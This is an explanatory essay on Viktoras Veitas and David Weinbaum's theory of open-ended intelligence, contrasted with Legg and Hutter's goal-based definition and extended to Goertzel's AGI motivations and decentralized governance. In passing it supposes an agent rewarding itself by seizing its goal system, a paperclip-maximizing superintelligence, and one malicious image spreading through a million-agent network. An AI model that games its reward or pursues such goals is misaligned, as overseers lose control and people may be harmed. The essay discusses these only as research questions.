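# Viktoras Veitas on open-ended intelligence and decentralized AGI

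## Who Veitas is, and the definition of intelligence the work disputes

Viktoras Kabir Veitas is a researcher in artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the co-founder and chief executive of NuNet, a decentralized computing company. AGI means AI able to do any intellectual task a human can do, and possibly more. Theories of AGI usually start with a machine that already has a goal and define intelligence by how well it pursues that goal. Veitas and a collaborator, David Weinbaum, who also goes by Weaver, ask how agents with goals come to exist, a process they call open-ended intelligence. If they are right, much of the debate about how to measure or control such machines starts too late, because it takes their goals as given.

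### Career and publications

Veitas came to the subject from business. NuNet's biography lists a degree in business administration (1997), a master's in international business management (2007) and another in AI (2009), along with years of strategic consulting, negotiation and policy design. Veitas joined the Center Leo Apostel, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), in February 2012, according to the Flemish research database (researchportal.be, *Viktoras Veitas*). The early papers with Weinbaum came from the Global Brain Institute, also at VUB, which is named for the idea that people, computers and the links between them are becoming a kind of nervous system for society.

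In the doctoral thesis *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems*, Veitas (2019) looked for a way to turn open-ended intelligence into software. Veitas combined the actor model, in which independent programs interact only by sending messages, with graph computing, in which programs move through data stored as a network, and tested the design in simulations of a decentralized exchange system. In the announcement of the defence, *PhD defense Kabir Veitas "Synthetic Cognitive Development"*, the supervisor, Heylighen (2019), wrote that Veitas had developed the underlying theory with Weinbaum. Weinbaum sat on the examining committee, as did Ben Goertzel, the AGI researcher who heads the decentralized AI network SingularityNET. SingularityNET's foundation helped to fund the work.

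Veitas was also an AI researcher at SingularityNET, and NuNet began as a spinoff from it. NuNet dates its founding to 2018 and names Veitas, Weinbaum and Goertzel as co-founders.

The author order varies across Veitas's joint work with Weinbaum, which matters when citing it. "A World of Views" appeared as an extended abstract in 2014 and as a book chapter in 2015. The Flemish database lists Weinbaum first on both, though at least one other citation puts Veitas first. *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2014) states that both contributed equally, and a journal version came out in 2017. *Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) contains the critique discussed below, and a ten-page version and a longer article followed in 2016. Veitas is first author of *Living Cognitive Society* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2016), which applies the theory to social change. The thesis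 is the only one of these works that Veitas wrote alone.

The main theory papers are joint work, usually with Weinbaum's name first. Weinbaum gave the keynote on open-ended intelligence at the AGI Conference's *Workshop on Synthetic Cognitive Development and Integrated-Distributed Agency (IDA)*, and in the thesis Veitas credits Weinbaum with working out the metaphysics in depth. The computing model is the part that is most clearly Veitas's own.

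### Decentralization and alignment

A decentralized system consists of many parts that act independently, with no single controller. Veitas uses the word to describe both how minds work and who owns AI. In the thesis, Veitas holds that all intelligence is decentralized to some degree, since a brain depends on the interaction of its neurons and an insect colony on its pheromone trails. In The Cryptonomist's *Interview with Nunet, a global economy of decentralized computing*, Veitas contrasts AI that nobody owns or controls with the centrally controlled AI of the big technology companies. One kind of decentralization can exist without the other, since a single company can own a neural network that spreads its computation over thousands of chips.

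Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want from it. The theory papers contain little direct discussion of it. Veitas comes closer in the thesis, where he suggests that the fear of AI exterminating humanity resonates partly because people keep reducing intelligence to efficient optimization, which machines look likely to do better. This leaves open whether the fear is justified, but it shows why a dispute over the definition of intelligence could matter for safety, because someone who thinks that intelligence is simply the pursuit of goals will look for the danger in the goals.

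### The goal-based definition

The definition in dispute comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists who both later worked at Google DeepMind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed the definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had offered and distilled them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

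$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action (or a probability for each possible action). An environment, μ, is a rule that responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The set E contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the total reward that π is expected to collect in μ.

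The remaining term weights each environment according to its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts for 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description for about a millionth. The sum of the weighted scores is Υ, the agent's universal intelligence.

IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, has a very low Υ because it scores highly in one fairly complex environment and badly in nearly all others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations would have a higher Υ. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has the highest possible Υ. No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K.

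Some critics object to how the definition weights environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance across many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to justify giving simple environments more weight. Weinbaum and Veitas would object whatever the weights were, because they dispute the picture of an agent facing an environment, in which they find four presumptions.

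### The boundary between agent and environment

The definition assumes a clear boundary between the agent and its environment. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that such boundaries have to form, often gradually, and that this process may itself express a kind of intelligence that the definition does not cover.

Hutter has since conceded much of this. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI resembles a person playing a video game who watches the screen and presses buttons but never considers that the game could be computing the player's thoughts. A real AGI would be part of the world it models, and the laws of physics would apply to its computations. Researchers call this the problem of embedded agency.

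The obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same rules it uses for everything else. Wyeth and Hutter proved that, for some sequences of actions, an agent repaired this way never reliably learns even a world that only repeats each action back as the reward. A standard correction to the agent's probabilities restores learning in deterministic worlds. Nobody knows yet whether the agent would ever choose the sequences that prevent learning.

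*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter also co-wrote, goes further by giving agents beliefs about whole universes that include themselves. This changes how they act when, for example, two identical copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. An agent that sees itself as separate from the world defects, but an embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice, and cooperates because that brings it more reward. The embedded agent therefore still pursues reward, even though it no longer sees itself as separate from the world.

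*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes agent and environment as a single process with no outside input, but it still labels some of the symbols as actions and others as observations. Work of this kind lets an agent reason about a boundary that already exists. It doesn't explain how the boundary arose, so Weinbaum and Veitas still have a point on that question.

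### An environment given in advance

Weinbaum and Veitas next object that the environment has a fixed character, which the agent can discover but never change. In Legg and Hutter's formalism, the environment's response depends on the whole history, including everything the agent has done, so an agent can burn down a forest or found a city. But it cannot change the underlying rule that determines how the world responds. Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledge that actions have effects within the limits set by this rule, but they object to the limits themselves. The objection is much weaker if the rule is something like the laws of physics.

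They also conclude, more specifically, that the definition leaves out environments containing other intelligent agents, which is wrong as stated. Such agents may respond in ways that nobody could infer without knowing their goals, and those goals may still be forming during the interaction. But Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that if the other players follow computable strategies in a computable game, one program can simulate the game and those players together. That program is an environment in E, even if the players' goals change or form during the game, as long as some program could generate their behaviour.

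AIXI can learn about any computable opponent, but AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses do not include a second AIXI. Game theorists call the general version of this difficulty the grain of truth problem. A player who learns by updating probabilities will come to predict the other players if the player's initial beliefs give their actual strategies any nonzero probability. But when players all reason about one another, it is hard to find a set of strategies that is rich enough to be interesting and also contains the best responses to the strategies in it.

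*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proposed a solution that Wyeth and colleagues extended and corrected. Both works rely on a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device, and that sometimes answers at random where a definite answer would produce a contradiction. Wyeth and colleagues used it to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. They also proved that suitable learners that start without knowing the game or each other end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain much by switching strategy alone. An algorithm can approximate the oracle as closely as desired, but it cannot determine how close it has come.

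So the theory can handle agents that model their equals. But the game still sets the source of each player's rewards, and the learner's own goal never forms during play.

### A given goal

The dispute centres on goals. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that setting a goal defines a problem, and that general intelligence starts earlier, in working out what the problems are. They consider whether an agent could have a "universal goal" that covers all goals, much as AIXI's starting beliefs cover all computable environments. They call this absurd, because any action that served one part of such a goal would damage some other part. Having a goal means favouring some outcomes over others, and an agent can act intelligently only if it has such a preference.

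The argument seems sound, but Legg and Hutter do not need a universal goal because they average the agent's performance over many separate tasks. One environment may reward winning at chess and another losing, but the agent never has to do both at once. It learns from the reward signal which environment it is in. Legg and Hutter describe the agent's goal as fixed in the narrow sense that it always seeks reward, and flexible in the broad sense that almost anything might produce the reward.

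Weinbaum and Veitas observe that environments do not really provide rewards; some states are merely better than others for an agent that already has goals. Legg and Hutter had made much the same point eight years earlier. They granted that the universe has no built-in rewards for particular agents, and that a more accurate model would have an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that evaluates the state of the world. They included the goal system in the environment for convenience. If the agent had full control over the goal system, the framework would fail, because a perfect agent would always give itself the maximum reward.

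Even the three-part model takes the goal system as its starting point, so the theory doesn't cover how goals form. Legg and Hutter would probably accept this, because in their view an intelligence with no objective would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. Weinbaum and Veitas need to show that such an intelligence can be observed in the process that produces an objective.

### Given capacities

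The last presumption is that the agent starts with the ability to remember, compute and match actions to observations. Weinbaum and Veitas write that intelligent agents do not appear ready-made and that some evolutionary process must have produced them.

This is a weak objection to the formula, because Legg and Hutter deliberately put no conditions on the agent's insides and measure only what it achieves, just as one can time a runner without a theory of how legs evolved. It is a stronger objection to AIXI as a model of what an intelligent being is, because AIXI has unlimited computing power from the start and so has no need to develop. Wyeth and Hutter admit a related gap in the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles, and it is a large one for anyone worried about AGI. That version also has unbounded computation, and they cannot say how it would treat recursive self-improvement, in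 which an AI repeatedly makes itself more capable.

### A complement to the standard view

Weinbaum and Veitas write that open-ended intelligence "precedes and complements" the goal-based definition rather than replaces it. In his thesis, Veitas accepts that the goal-directed view has proved its practical value in psychology, robotics and AI. But he treats optimization as a special case of a broader process, and in the 2015 paper he and Weinbaum argue that a truly general AI will remain beyond understanding unless the open-ended view complements the goal-based one.

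Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledge that their approach is less precise, because the fewer assumptions a theory makes, the harder it is to state formally. Wyeth and Hutter raise the same worry about an earlier model by Orseau and Ring, in which the agent is only a collection of bits inside the environment's computation. They say the model seems to capture every problem of embedded agency, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

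## How agents, goals and values form in open-ended intelligence

Weinbaum and Veitas first looked at children to explain where agents and goals come from. In *Synthetic Cognitive Development*, they argue that people develop general intelligence through a long process, so a theory of general intelligence should describe that process in terms that would also apply to a swarm, an institution or a machine.

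### Growth through integration and disintegration

The psychologist Jean Piaget divided childhood into stages. During the first two years, a baby progresses from reflexes to repeating actions that have interesting effects, then to looking for hidden objects, and finally to imagining new ways of doing things. Robert Kegan, a later psychologist, called such stages "evolutionary truces". With each new truce, something that was part of the self becomes an object the person can examine.

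Weinbaum and Veitas use cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, to explain why the truces end. While dissonance is low, a mind develops along a fairly predictable path. When it rises, old structures break down and development could go in several directions, until the mind settles into a new, more complex arrangement. This cycle is not inherently limited to the stages psychologists have observed. Adults may rarely reach new stages only because little in their surroundings pushes them to.

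There is little evidence for the cycle. The experiments cited in the paper show that people become aroused and feel bad when their beliefs conflict, but they don't show that the conflict moves people to a higher stage. The paper's curve of rising and falling dissonance is a sketch that isn't based on data.

The cycle also has to be regulated, and Weinbaum and Veitas suggest that emotions do this in people by making the mind more or less sensitive to its surroundings. They generalize this idea as a "value modulating system", which draws on a 1994 model by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues. In that model, signals spread widely through the brain and change how readily its connections adapt. A value of this kind speeds up or slows down the selection of connections, but doesn't determine which ones survive. The system starts with a few innate values, such as "food is good", and acquires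 new ones that predict behaviour related to the innate ones. Friston's group had shown this in a simulated nervous system, and Weinbaum and Veitas hypothesize that it could happen in any developing system.

### From conflict to structure

The 2015 paper *Open Ended Intelligence* extends the process beyond minds. It relies on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon's idea of individuation, the process by which an individual thing forms and keeps changing. Individuation starts with incompatible elements that have to interact.

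Weinbaum and Veitas give the example of two people arguing. Each wants to persuade the other, and this tension keeps the exchange going. One of them may be persuaded, or they may discover that they disagree more deeply than they thought, and the argument may turn into a fight. Anything they agree on becomes common ground that both will support in future, though the remaining disagreements can drive further change or undo the agreement. In the extreme case, the two don't share a language and must work out whether a strong hug is a greeting or a threat.

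Simondon's name for the mechanism is transduction. Weinbaum and Veitas write it as a chain of structures (S) and operations (O):

$$S_1 \to O_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to S_3 \to \dots$$

In the argument, S₁ could be what the two people already agree on, O₁ a round of discussion, and S₂ the new state of agreement, which makes some next moves possible and rules out others. In his thesis, Veitas treats each link as a function. An operation turns one structure into the next, so S₂ = O₁(S₁), and a structure likewise turns one operation into the next. (He writes the second function as O₂ = S₁(O₁), though in the chain S₂ stands between the two operations.) Each step depends on the whole history before it.

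Simondon's simplest example of transduction is a crystal growing in a solution, where each layer of molecules serves as the base for the next. But the rule for adding a layer stays the same, so a better analogy is a program that rewrites its own code, because its code and data change each other.

The same difference separates transduction from ordinary self-organization. Water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a vibration turns it to ice, but the physics of water molecules fixes both states in advance. Veitas contrasts this with a financial market, where the possible states change as traders act on the prices they expect and their trades move those prices. A small random fall can frighten traders into selling, which makes the price fall further.

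Weinbaum and Veitas conclude that nobody can deduce the outcome of such a process from general principles or infer it from similar cases, because every incompatibility is unique. This is too strong. Every argument between spouses is unique too, but a friend who has watched a dozen of them can often guess how the next will end. And if a computer can run the process, a second computer can predict it by running the same program from the same starting point. A more defensible claim is that there may be no way to find out which goals will form without running the process. That would still be a problem for anyone who wants to check an AI's goals in advance.

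### Levels and groupings

Weinbaum and Veitas arrange the process in levels, which they call strata. Each stratum is a population of agents, and each agent consists of interacting agents from the stratum below. Cells make up organs, for example, and people make up organizations. Higher strata depend on reasonably stable parts beneath them and usually change more slowly. Agents at the bottom don't need goals, as long as they affect one another in ways that change how they act later.

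Within a stratum, the paper describes three kinds of grouping:

- A loose cluster is a set of agents that happen to affect one another more than they affect the rest. If interactions that have already occurred become more likely to recur, the cluster's boundary sharpens.
- A self-sustaining closure is a network in which every process depends on others in the network and supports others in turn. A living cell is the standard example.
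- A fluid identity lies between the two. Its members and connections change a few at a time, so it stays recognizable from one moment to the next but may end up completely different from how it began.

Weinbaum and Veitas think that most real individuals, including people, are fluid identities, and that intelligence expands most in this middle region.

Such groups hold together because agents can change whom they deal with, as people in a multilingual crowd drift towards those who speak their language, and can adjust their own behaviour to suit one another. The 2014 paper lists what might make two agents compatible: they are active at the same time, they respond to the same meaning, or they jointly perform some function. Weinbaum and Veitas admit that the test of shared meaning is underspecified without a context. The test of joint function can use a standard from outside the group, which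 reintroduces goals at the higher levels.

Weinbaum and Veitas call the whole activity sense-making, the forming of distinctions, objects and relations out of interactions that at first have no order. It doesn't require an observer to exist beforehand, because whoever makes sense of the world forms along with it. In machine learning, "open-endedness" usually means that a system keeps producing artifacts that are both novel and learnable to an observer. That definition judges what the system produces and assumes an observer who can already learn, whereas Weinbaum and Veitas want to explain how observers arise.

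Weinbaum and Veitas use biological evolution as their main evidence that a process without a goal can be intelligent. A wing looks like a solution to the problem of flying, but nobody posed that problem, and we can identify it only in hindsight. They say that evolution deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else does. It's a good example of goals appearing late, since evolution had no goal but produced animals that pursue food and mates. Weinbaum and Veitas also attribute limited intelligence to rivers, galaxies and wars, which makes it hard to know where to stop applying the concept. A concept this broad needs some way to tell more intelligence from less.

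### Where values come from

Weinbaum and Veitas argue that values are products of individuation too, and use a market price as an example. In a large market, buyers and sellers in different places may at first agree on very different prices for the same good. As information about these deals spreads, the differences shrink, and everyone ends up responding to a price that nobody chose. They call a value that hasn't yet settled a proto-value. Once settled, a value resists change and helps define whatever maintains it, as a steady body temperature helps define a mammal.

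The example shows how a shared value can form among people who already want things, but not how wanting starts. Weinbaum and Veitas can reply that the buyers' wants formed earlier, at a lower stratum. In their model, values pass between levels, with those below limiting which interactions are possible and those above favouring some interactions over others. But the same question then arises about the lower stratum. At the lowest level they need patterns that reinforce themselves without anyone wanting anything, and for this they rely on a tendency to form habits. They say this tendency is itself an outcome of individuation, yet they suggest in a footnote that it reflects a bias towards order in the nature of things. If so, the theory begins with something that works like a value, though it is much less specific than a goal.

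This account departs from enactivism, the theory of mind that Weinbaum and Veitas otherwise follow most closely. Enactivists hold that a living thing brings forth a meaningful world by acting in it. For Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues, a situation has value to the extent that it helps or threatens a fragile, self-sustaining network, so the first value is always the preservation of identity. Weinbaum and Veitas object that some sense-making must happen before there is an identity to preserve, and that it has no bias towards preserving anything. They accept that at this stage "there is still no one for whom sense is being made". An enactivist could answer that meaning has to be meaning for someone, in which case the disagreement is partly about how to use the word "meaning".

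They also have a more substantial disagreement about whether falling apart is always a failure. It is if preserving identity comes first, but for Weinbaum and Veitas it can be a step in development. They add in a footnote to the 2014 paper that values from a higher level may destabilize individuals whose existence no longer matters at that level. This is more troubling if the individuals are people.

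### Measuring integration and complexity

To say how much open-ended intelligence a group shows, Weinbaum and Veitas adapt measures that Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi developed for the brain. The measures use entropy, H, which expresses in bits how uncertain a state is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The integration of a population P with N agents is

$$I(P) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i) - H(P)$$

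where H(p_i) is the entropy of one agent and H(P) is the entropy of the population as a whole. If the agents are independent, their entropies add up exactly to H(P) and the integration is zero. The more their states depend on one another, the higher it gets.

To find boundaries, the cluster index compares the integration inside a group X with the group's ties to everything else:

$$CI(X) = \frac{I(X)}{MI(X, P-X)}$$

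MI stands for mutual information, the number of bits that the state of one part reveals about the other. It equals H(X) + H(P−X) − H(P). A group with an index far above 1 counts as a distinct cluster.

The third measure, operational complexity, is supposed to capture how many distinct behaviours the whole group can show. Its formula divides the population in two in every possible way:

$$OC(P) = \sum_{k=1}^{N/2} \left\langle MI(X_j^k, P-X_j^k) \right\rangle$$

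Here X_j^k is one of the possible groups of k agents, and the angle brackets mean the average over all groups of that size.

Four agents, each equally likely to be in state 0 or 1, might be independent, copy each other in two separate pairs, or all copy one another.

| Four agents | H(P) | I(P) | OC(P) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Two independent pairs of copies | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |
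| Four identical copies | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the two pairs, each agent shares 1 bit of mutual information with the other three, because its partner is among them. Of the six ways to choose two agents, two select a complete pair and give 0 bits, and the other four split both pairs and give 2 bits. The average is 1.33 bits, so the total is 1 + 1.33 = 2.33 bits.

Weinbaum and Veitas write that independent agents have the highest operational complexity, but the formula in their appendix gives such agents zero. Their description fits H(P), which is highest when agents are independent. The formula instead measures how much can be learned about parts of the group from the other parts. The 2014 paper uses the same formula but states more cautiously that independent agents "could have been said" to have the highest complexity because their entropy is at its maximum.

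The mismatch matters because Weinbaum and Veitas want intelligence to depend on a balance between integration and complexity. They write it as a function of the two, $Int_t(P) = \mathcal{F}(I_t(P), OC_t(P))$, where t is time, but never specify the function. Adding the measures gives 5 for the four copies and 4.33 for the two pairs, and multiplying them gives 6 and 4.67. Either way the most redundant group scores highest, although Weinbaum and Veitas treat extreme redundancy as a lack of interesting behaviour. Multiplying I(P) by H(P) instead would give 0 for the independent agents, 4 for the pairs and 3 for the copies, which is the ranking their description requires. They don't propose this, and one toy example isn't enough to justify it.

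The cluster index has problems too. Each separate pair is a perfect cluster, but it shares no information with the rest, so the formula divides by zero. Among 100 identical copies, any 99 have an index of 98, which suggests a sharply distinct group even though the remaining copy is identical to them. Weinbaum and Veitas note that their simplified formulas ignore differences in group size, and that alone is enough to produce the false boundary here.

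### What the theory still lacks

Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledge a more basic limitation of their measures, which depend only on the statistics of the signals that agents exchange. That may be enough for neurons, but among people a signal's meaning and its effect on the receiver also matter. The measures also don't show whether influence runs in both directions. For example, two radios tuned to the same station have high mutual information but no effect on each other. Weinbaum and Veitas therefore call for a measure of coordination and another of how resilient an individual is once it has formed. They also doubt whether individuation can be fully quantified.

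A working simulation was also missing in 2015, and would help to show whether truly open-ended systems are possible in practice. Veitas's thesis software was a step towards one. Its data network serves as the structure, and the programs moving through it serve as the operations. Each program leaves traces that affect what later programs do. This is stigmergy, the indirect coordination ants achieve with pheromone trails, and Veitas treats it as a special case of transduction. In his 1,554 simulations, programs linked similar items and searched for a loop of compatible trades.

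The simulations show that the software can support the basic S→O→S pattern, but they don't show open-ended intelligence. Veitas placed the loop in the network beforehand, specified the agents and what they offered, and measured how quickly the programs found the loop. Neither values nor a new kind of agent formed. He makes part of this criticism himself. He argues that an experiment that measures progress towards a set goal favours methods designed for set goals, and that a fair comparison would also need tasks that test how a system copes with uncertainty. He writes that such tasks are harder to design and may not fit the usual method of testing hypotheses. If he is right, it will be hard to find out whether the theory works.

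### Goertzel's two-part goal

In the post *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, Ben Goertzel tries to turn open-ended intelligence into a motivation for AGI. He credits the idea to Weinbaum's 2018 doctoral thesis rather than to Weinbaum's joint papers with Veitas. He wrote the post between 2018 and 2022, since he calls the thesis "soon to be a book" and Center Leo Apostel's *Open-ended Intelligence in the light of Gilbert Simondon's philosophy of individuation* dates the book to 2022.

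Goertzel defines open-ended intelligence as a system's ability to maintain its individual existence and also to transform into something beyond what it now is, in unpredictable situations and with limited resources. He derives two goals from this definition. G0 is to stay an individual and to transcend oneself, and G1 is to make G0 possible for all systems.

The two halves of G0 conflict, because a system that protects its present form may never become anything else, but if it changes radically it may not survive as the same individual. Yet only a strong individual can drive a radical change, so Goertzel expects the two halves to alternate, with long stretches of gradual change and sudden jumps. This is close to the cycle of integration and disintegration in the 2014 paper.

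Goertzel proposes to handle the conflict with paraconsistent logic, in which a statement can be both true and false without making every other statement true. Someone who is growing up, for example, both is and isn't the same person as before. A standard reward-maximizing system combines the evidence for and against an action into a single number. Goertzel would have the system keep both sides, since it may learn something from each, and revise its definitions of actions and rewards as it learns. In OpenCog, his AGI software project, rules already take the form "this context and this procedure imply this goal". He suggests reading the "and" and the "imply" paraconsistently, but reports no experiment in the post. The existing code could represent the new truth values, but it might need different methods for choosing inferences.

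Goertzel's version also changes the theory. Weinbaum and Veitas deny that any value has to come first, and they criticize enactivism for putting the preservation of identity first. Goertzel calls G0 the core goal of every open-ended intelligence, and half of G0 is the preservation of identity. He does allow that a system might have no top-level motivation, with motives forming and dissolving over time, which is closer to the original theory. An engineer may need a starting goal to build a system, but an account that starts with a goal no longer explains how goals arise without one.

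The post then discusses the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical superintelligence that cares only about turning the universe into paperclips. Goertzel argues that no open-ended intelligence would pursue such a goal, because achieving it would destroy the intelligence as an individual without turning it into anything greater. He grants that a paperclip maximizer may still be possible, but would class it as a "rogue physical process", like an atom bomb, rather than as a general intelligence. Such a process could still kill people, as atom bombs do.

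G1 is the goal that would protect everyone else, but it doesn't follow from G0, because a system could preserve and transform itself while preventing others from doing the same. Goertzel speculates that the universe may tend towards G1, and that this would act as an immune system against paperclip maximizers, but he gives no evidence for either claim. He says near the start of the post that he doesn't fully justify its harder conclusions.

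## The world of views and the safety case for many intelligences

Goertzel's proposal relies on each machine's motives for safety, whereas Veitas and Weinbaum had earlier looked for it in how a whole society of intelligences is organized. In *A World of Views* (2014), they imagine humans, machines and mixtures of the two living side by side, each guided by a worldview (a set of beliefs, values and ways of acting). They treat the technological Singularity, the predicted point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and rapidly improves itself, as the latest stage of a process that began with toolmaking about 2.5 million years ago. They ask how society can get through this stage without collapsing.

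### Why progress makes society fragile

Technology lets people do more with less, which also enlarges the effects of their mistakes. Veitas and Weinbaum say three features of modern life make this worse. Dense connections can turn a local outbreak into a pandemic. Feedback loops, like the one between traders' fears and share prices, can turn small disturbances into crashes. As change accelerates, events arrive faster than institutions can make sense of them.

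Living things also do more with less, yet life as a whole is not fragile. A person loses thousands of neurons a day with little effect, but one faulty bit can cause a major malfunction in a large computer. Veitas and Weinbaum think the difference arises because engineers design for efficiency and leave little slack. Governments, armies and supply chains have the same weakness.

They think tighter control makes things worse, and compare it to protecting an injured limb long after it has healed, until stiffness leaves it more vulnerable than before. Control also depends on prediction, which is getting harder. The heights of 1,000 people give a good idea of how tall the tallest person alive might be, but no sample of fortunes can show how rich the richest person is. Many social quantities, such as the number of people a news story reaches, behave more like wealth than like height.

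Veitas and Weinbaum see three possible futures. A cascade of disasters could bring society down, or people could try to force progress under control, probably using violence and losing many of its benefits. They hope for the third, a future of abundance and growing intelligence.

### Diversity, modularity and openness

To reach that future, they want society to become antifragile, Nassim Taleb's term for gaining from shocks and disorder instead of merely surviving them. Their model is biological evolution, which tries endless variations, loses little when one fails, and builds on those that succeed. Suppose each experiment uses resources worth *c* and has a probability *p* of bringing a gain *G*. The expected net gain per experiment is *pG* − *c*, so even if 99 in 100 fail, the strategy comes out ahead on average whenever *G* is more than 100 times *c*. Nobody has to predict which experiment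 will succeed, though Veitas and Weinbaum add in a footnote that prediction works better when the environment is fairly stable.

They think a society can copy this strategy if its worldviews have three properties:

- Diversity means there are several ways of doing the same thing, so that one can take over when another fails.
- Modularity lets a community replace one belief or practice without rebuilding everything else, which limits the damage from a bad one.
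- Openness lets communities borrow what has worked elsewhere. Each still filters what it takes in, much as a cell membrane does.

People who share a worldview would deal mostly with one another, so a failed experiment would stay fairly local. Other communities would copy successful ones.

### Governance without a centre

Veitas and Weinbaum call the political side of this vision distributed social governance. Groups formed around shared worldviews would replace nation states. Anyone could belong to several groups, leave them easily and choose which projects to fund, such as a mission to Mars. Temporary coalitions would manage common problems, and if one fell apart, others with overlapping roles would take over its work. Their main precedent is open-source software. Eight programmers started the Apache web server in 1995, and by 2013 it ran about 51% of the world's internet servers.

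The system would coordinate these groups without imposing values on them. For example, Veitas and Weinbaum say it would not set a norm of protecting the weak from the powerful. A group could adopt that norm for itself, but nothing would bind a powerful group that rejected it.

Veitas and Weinbaum want a common platform that lets different intelligences share physical and computational space and that preserves "the conditions of abundance". Cooperation would be voluntary except for the support this platform needs. They don't say who would enforce this or any other duty, or who could act against an agent that attacked the platform. They rely instead on education in dialogue and negotiation, and on abundance making aggressive competition pointless. But abundance depends on first getting through the dangerous period.

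In *Living Cognitive Society*, Veitas and Weinbaum apply these ideas to present-day society and leave more room for order. They call society "viscous", a mix of stability and fluidity, with institutions as temporary "islands of stability". They compare this to photography: a short exposure makes moving cars look still, while a long one makes them disappear. A state may likewise look permanent only because people watch it for a short time. They write that disorder is "simply not a viable solution for society", in the published wording quoted in P2P Foundation's *Society as a Living Cognitive System*.

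So the world they describe could include a temporary regulator, and they aren't arguing for chaos. But they reject any central body or trusted party in overall charge, and they leave the details of governance to future research. Temporary institutions also seem a poor fit for permanent dangers, because people would still know how to make a pathogen after the coalition that formed to contain it had disbanded.

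### The safety argument

Veitas does not seem to have published a direct argument about AI alignment or how to prevent an AI catastrophe. The abstract of *A World of Views* comes closest, proposing antifragility as a way to reduce the "existential risks" of the transition. It also suggests that humans and machines would be less likely to fight if they stopped thinking in terms of "us and them", because agents act on their models of one another. In the interview with The Cryptonomist, Veitas objects that big technology companies can use AI to shut out competitors, but he doesn't present decentralization as a safety measure. Goertzel does so in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, where he calls his own decentralized framework the strongest available bet for avoiding catastrophe.

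A safety argument can still be built from the 2014 paper:

1. Nobody can predict complex societies well enough to control them.
2. Tightly coupled systems tend to fail as a whole.
3. Diverse, modular systems keep failures local.
4. The failures that still happen are survivable.
5. Therefore, self-organization should replace control wherever possible.

Veitas and Weinbaum state the first three premises and the conclusion, but they assume the fourth premise. They say that society will become antifragile if it doesn't collapse first, and that people should try "very hard" to avoid fatal errors, but they don't show that people will succeed. Applying the argument to AGI is a further inference, because they include intelligent machines in their society but never claim that many AGIs would be safer than one.

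### Prediction and control

The first premise is plausible if control means planning a society in detail, but many forms of control require much less knowledge. A fuse works without anyone predicting which appliance will fail, and a stock exchange can halt trading after a steep fall before anyone knows the cause.

Unpredictability is also a problem for self-organization, because no one can promise that people will like a result that can't be foreseen. In the 2015 paper, Weinbaum and Veitas admit that open-ended intelligence seems "inherently unpredictable as to its final products" and is therefore hard to put to a useful purpose. They suggest studying whether people can guide it. In *Safety Is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) treat the same property as a hazard and argue that AI systems that keep producing novelty are hard to align, predict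 and control.

### Coupling and centralization

Networks of AI systems provide good evidence for the second premise. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 articles eight times each, in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested whether it could still answer factual questions about the articles. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60%. They also describe other researchers' work in which one malicious image could compromise a network of up to a million AI agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size, so doubling the network would add a roughly fixed number of steps.

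These failures spread through the connections between agents without needing a central controller. Veitas and Weinbaum tend to treat tight coupling and central control as one problem, but either can occur without the other. For example, a government can keep emergency supplies in separate warehouses, and a network that nobody runs can pass an error to every member within minutes.

Self-organization can also create centres of power. Veitas and Weinbaum themselves point out that the internet began as a network of fairly equal nodes and came to depend on a few giants, including Google and Amazon. They hope peer-to-peer technology will reverse this. But if hubs tend to form again, someone may have to keep breaking them up.

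### Whether diversity contains failures

The third premise depends on how independent the failures are. If ten communities each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the causes are unrelated, but one in ten if they all share the same flaw. Hammond and colleagues expect many AI agents to run on a small number of similar models trained on overlapping data, so a million agents might provide little diversity. They suggest diversifying the agents and their underlying models as one remedy, which is a point in favour of Veitas and Weinbaum.

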